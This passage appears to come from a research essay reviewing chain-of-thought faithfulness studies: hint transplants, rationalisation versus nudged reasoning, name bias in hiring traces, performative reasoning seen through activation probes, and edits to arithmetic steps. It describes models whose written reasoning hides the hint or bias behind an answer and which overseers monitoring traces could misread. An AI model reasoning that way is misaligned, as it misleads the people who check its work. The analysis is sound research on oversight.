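Let $g(i)$ be the chance of the hinted answer when the model continues without the hint from the first $i$ sentences of a hinted trace. For a trace of $N$ sentences,

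$$g(N) - g(0) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[g(i) - g(i-1)\big]$$

Each term is the advantage of one sentence for the model without the hint, where the reward is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer. If the model had written the traces without the hint, these advantages would average zero, because a prefix's value is the average over everything the model might write next. An average above zero therefore shows that the hint changed what the model wrote.

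But the average has to include every hinted trace, not just those that end in the hinted answer. Suppose the model gives that answer 20 percent of the time without the hint and 60 percent with it. Moving the traces to a prompt without the hint might give these results:

| Traces moved | Hinted answer at the start | Hinted answer after the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| All traces written with the hint | 20% | 56% |
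| All traces written without the hint | 20% | 20% |
| Written with the hint and ending in the hinted answer | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| Written without the hint and ending in the hinted answer | 20% | Nearly 100% |

In the first row, 36 points of the hint's 40-point effect come through the text. The last two rows are the same because any trace that supports an answer will usually lead the model to that answer again.

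Macar and colleagues used only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the height of the climb doesn't measure how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. The climb's gradual shape may not be specific to hints. With thinking on, most of the wrong answers Du and colleagues studied also built up gradually, even though their prompts contained no hint. A useful control would be to transplant unhinted traces that happened to reach the same wrong answer.

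The experiment shows that the hinted reasoning was not obviously flawed, because a model without the hint could have backtracked as soon as it continued from the biased text, and it mostly did not. Macar and colleagues also report that "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when a hint was present, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. This comparison covers all the traces, so their choice of examples doesn't affect it.

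### Nudged reasoning or rationalisation

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes some traces as post-hoc rationalisation, where the model justifies an answer without disclosing the bias behind it. It found such cases even with naturally worded questions. Macar and colleagues prefer the term "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly shifts many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack, and the answer comes from a real but biased process. They grant that their results also partly fit rationalisation, since the hint encouraged arguments for the hinted answer.

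The transplant can't distinguish between these views. If the model's answer was fixed as B from the start and it then wrote a good argument for B, that text would also lead a model without the hint to answer B. A researcher has to resample with the hint in place to find out whether the answer was still open.

Du and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B and 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the community had most clearly judged the poster to be in the wrong. The cue was a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. They sampled one response per prompt and 50 rollouts from each sentence.

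| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that agree with the expert | 37% | 95% |
| Responses with at least one consequential step | 58% | 15% |
| Steps that are consequential | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The cue mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a step can't raise a probability of 95 percent by more than ten points. The drop also appeared among the 37 posts on which the model agreed with the expert anyway, so the cue made the outcome more certain even where it didn't change the outcome. In the five responses that didn't follow the cue, the steps mattered about as much as they did without it, but five is too few to support a conclusion.

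In one response, the model wrote that "the expert thinks the author is not in the wrong" and gave that as its answer. A hint test would class this trace as faithful because it mentions the cue. But the probability of that answer was close to 100 percent throughout, so the sentence that mentions the cue had no effect. (The model also decided that NTA, forum shorthand for "not the asshole", stood for "Never Too Agile", which made no difference either.)

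At first sight, Du and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the transplant experiment, in which the text had a large effect. An invented example shows how both can be true of the same trace:

| Chance of the hinted answer | Hint in the prompt | No hint in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 95% | 30% |
| After half of a hinted trace | 97% | 85% |

The same reasoning adds 2 points when the hint is present and 55 when it is absent. The hint and the reasoning are substitutes, like the plan and the check in the earlier example, so each looks unimportant while the other is present.

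Whether rationalisation or nudging is the better description probably depends on the strength of the hint. The expert's opinion raised a small model's agreement from 37 to 95 percent, which left little for the reasoning to change, so that case looks like rationalisation. Macar and colleagues point out that hints of the kind they used fail to change a model's answer more than 80 percent of the time. When a hint only makes an answer somewhat more likely, the answer is still undecided when the model starts to write, and nudging is the better description.

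### Names on a résumé

The same questions come up when the unmentioned influence is a candidate's name. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning traces for hiring decisions. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview people for a mid-level IT job, keeping the résumés the same but changing the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decision varied, generated 500 traces for each name, and resampled once from every sentence.

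With one rollout per sentence, the estimated effect of any single sentence is almost entirely noise, but the average effect can be measured for groups of similar sentences from thousands of traces. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified were among the most common sentences that strongly lowered the chance of an interview. Mentioning a skill unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often lowered it too.

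The model wrote some kinds of sentence more often for Black women and others more often for white men. The more a kind of sentence favoured the candidate, the more it tended to appear for Black women, with a correlation of 0.25. This correlation is weak but unlikely to be due to chance, and its direction matches the bias that earlier work had found in the decisions.

A separate regression estimated how much of the gap between these two groups passed through the sentences. In its simplest linear form, it is

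$$y = \alpha + \tau' x + \sum_{j=1}^{16}\theta_j b_j + e$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an interview, $x$ marks the candidate's group, $b_j$ is 1 if the trace contains a sentence of type $j$, and $e$ is an error term. If the total gap is $\tau$, the mediated share is $1 - \tau'/\tau$. A gap of 10 points that shrinks to 2.25 after adjusting for the sentences would give a share of 77.5 percent, which is the average that Macar and colleagues report. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. (They describe sorting the sentences into 32 types, but the regression uses 16.)

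This figure requires stronger assumptions than the resampled effects do. The researchers chose the names, so the total gap is free of confounding, but nobody assigned the sentences at random. The mediated share is causal only if nothing except the name influences both the sentences in the regression and the decision, and earlier parts of the trace almost certainly influence both.

Suppose the model selects 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other for interviews, and writes "this is a strong candidate" exactly when it is about to say yes. A regression that adjusts for that sentence would attribute the whole gap to it. But the model may have already decided before writing the sentence, in which case resampling it would show an effect near zero.

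The regression also assumes that a sentence has the same effect for both groups and that the effects of different sentences add up. Interference between steps makes this doubtful. Sorting sentences into types loses information, which could make the mediated share too low. The mediated share is also unstable when the total gap is small. If the gap is 1 point and the estimate of $\tau'$ is off by half a point, the share is off by 50 percentage points.

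The 77.5 percent figure is therefore better evidence that the traces differ between groups in ways that predict the decision than that the sentences cause most of the gap. A researcher could test the causal claim directly with a transplant, by taking a trace written for one name, swapping the name in both the prompt and the trace, and checking whether the decision follows the text or the name.

Even a perfect estimate of a step's effect would not make the stated reasons a full explanation of the outcome. If a model writes "overqualified" in its reasoning, that may lower a candidate's chances, but whether the model writes the word can depend partly on the candidate's name, which the model never mentions.

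### Reasoning after the answer is fixed

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes what would be good evidence that the written trace carries the reasoning. Changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, while adding the same amount of text without the relevant content should not have the same effect. The model's commitment to an answer should also follow the written steps rather than form in its hidden states beforehand.

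Many traces do poorly on the test of changing a step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* argues that traces full of low-scoring, "decorative" steps can't be trusted as a record of the model's computation or as a way to monitor it. But any of the three explanations above could account for a low score, and "decorative" fits only idle text. The warning about monitoring is sounder, because someone reading a trace could easily focus on steps that changed nothing.

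Boppana and colleagues studied when a model commits to its answer. They call reasoning performative when the model's activations already predict its final answer with confidence but the text doesn't reveal this. To measure how performative the reasoning was, they compared how quickly a probe of the activations and a monitor reading the text got better at predicting the final answer over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on exam questions that mostly test recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Commitment therefore followed the text closely only for DeepSeek-R1 on the science questions.

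In one case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 percent from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change. In another case, about Python, the probe predicted a wrong answer until the model wrote out a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. The probe's prediction then changed along with the text.

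Boppana and colleagues also tested whether backtracking and sudden realisations are performative. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or higher and never fell below that. Backtracking and realisations occurred at 2.0 percent of steps in these responses and 4.5 percent in the rest. They conclude that these behaviours reflect real uncertainty and appear "almost exclusively" where confidence shifts. A roughly twofold difference is some evidence for the link, but it doesn't support "almost exclusively". The timing was also inconsistent, since the text changed after the probe did in some comparisons and before it in others, and the pattern depended heavily on the time window they chose.

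A probe that predicts the answer shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model has stopped using what it writes. Someone who is 90 percent sure of an answer can still check it in earnest, even though most such checks will change nothing. To call the model's check a performance, a researcher would also need to know that a different result would not have changed the answer. Resampling can sometimes show this. If the check reveals a problem in a few of the rollouts, the researcher can compare the answers in those rollouts with the rest.

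### Judging importance from the text

If readers could tell which steps mattered, they could at least discount the others. Du and colleagues tested language models as judges and scored each on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the rest. The score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one, because about 2 percent of the steps were consequential.

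A judge that knew every step's true effect would still score below 1, because the labels come from noisy rollouts. Du and colleagues found a realistic maximum, which they call the noise ceiling, by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | About 0.02 |
| Best judge without special training | 0.065 |
| Trained judges, responses with a right answer | 0.065–0.10 |
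| Trained judges, responses with a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 |
| Noise ceiling | About 0.6 |

The wording of the task affected how well untrained judges ranked the steps. When Du and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance of the final answer at each point and then subtracted the estimates, the ranking was no better than random, regardless of the judge's size. When they asked directly for a step's importance, the score rose from 0.021 for the smallest judge to 0.065 for the best one, Qwen3.6-27B.

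Trained judges may do better on wrong answers simply because many wrong responses end with a made-up answer, and a judge can learn to flag that final step. Right answers have no such cue. Making the trained judges larger hardly improved their scores.

This is strong evidence that a step's wording is a poor guide to its importance, but much weaker evidence that the wording is false. A sentence can accurately describe a calculation without showing whether the outcome depended on it.

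### Interventions that change the mechanism

Step effects are most informative about faithfulness when a step has a precise meaning. If a trace contains "511 + 30 = 541" and a researcher changes 511 to 611, the sum should become 641. A result of exactly 641 is better evidence of faithfulness than some other change would be, because it shows that the model used the number as the text implies.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They took 256 traces that added two three-digit numbers in stages, edited one number at a time, and recorded GPT-OSS-20B's next result. Across five kinds of step, the model's result matched the edit only 39.3 percent of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the edited sum about half of the time and the original sum otherwise.

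They then let the model continue after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the error but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |

In one strange-looking example of the third kind, an edit changed the 100 to 500 in a solution to 252 + 175, and the model then wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which still equals 427. Kang and colleagues classify the last two kinds as justification of an answer the model had reached some other way. They also criticise tests, such as the one by Lanham and colleagues, that add a mistake and count how often the final answer stays the same. A model that corrects the mistake is using its reasoning, but these tests count it as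 ignoring the trace.

Their main claim is that the edit itself changes how the model works. In the sum above, 511 appears twice, first as the result of one addition and then as the start of the next. When they edited only the second copy, the next sum changed to match it 21.1 percent of the time. They then repeated the edit but fixed which earlier tokens the model drew on, by forcing it to use attention patterns recorded from other, unedited problems. The rate rose to 73.3 percent. With patterns recorded from edited problems, the rate was 14.7 percent. The model apparently draws less on a number that conflicts with the surrounding text, so a low rate after an edit doesn't show that the model ignores the number when nothing has been edited.

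Forcing attention patterns might itself create a dependence that doesn't normally exist, but a simpler result supports the same conclusion. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of 511, so that the text no longer contradicted itself at that point, the next sum matched the edit every time. The model treated 611 as an ordinary 611, which is also some evidence against the kind of private code that Levy and colleagues imagine. The experiments cover only short additions, which the model can often do without writing anything, so they may exaggerate how easily it can find the answer another way.

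The criticism applies most strongly to edits and least to resampling. Every resampled rollout is a run the model could have produced by itself, so it contains no foreign text. But resampling can't replace edits here, because after "511 + 30 =" the model will write 541 almost every time. Testing whether the next line depends on that sum therefore requires changing it by hand, and the model may process the changed sum differently from one it wrote itself.
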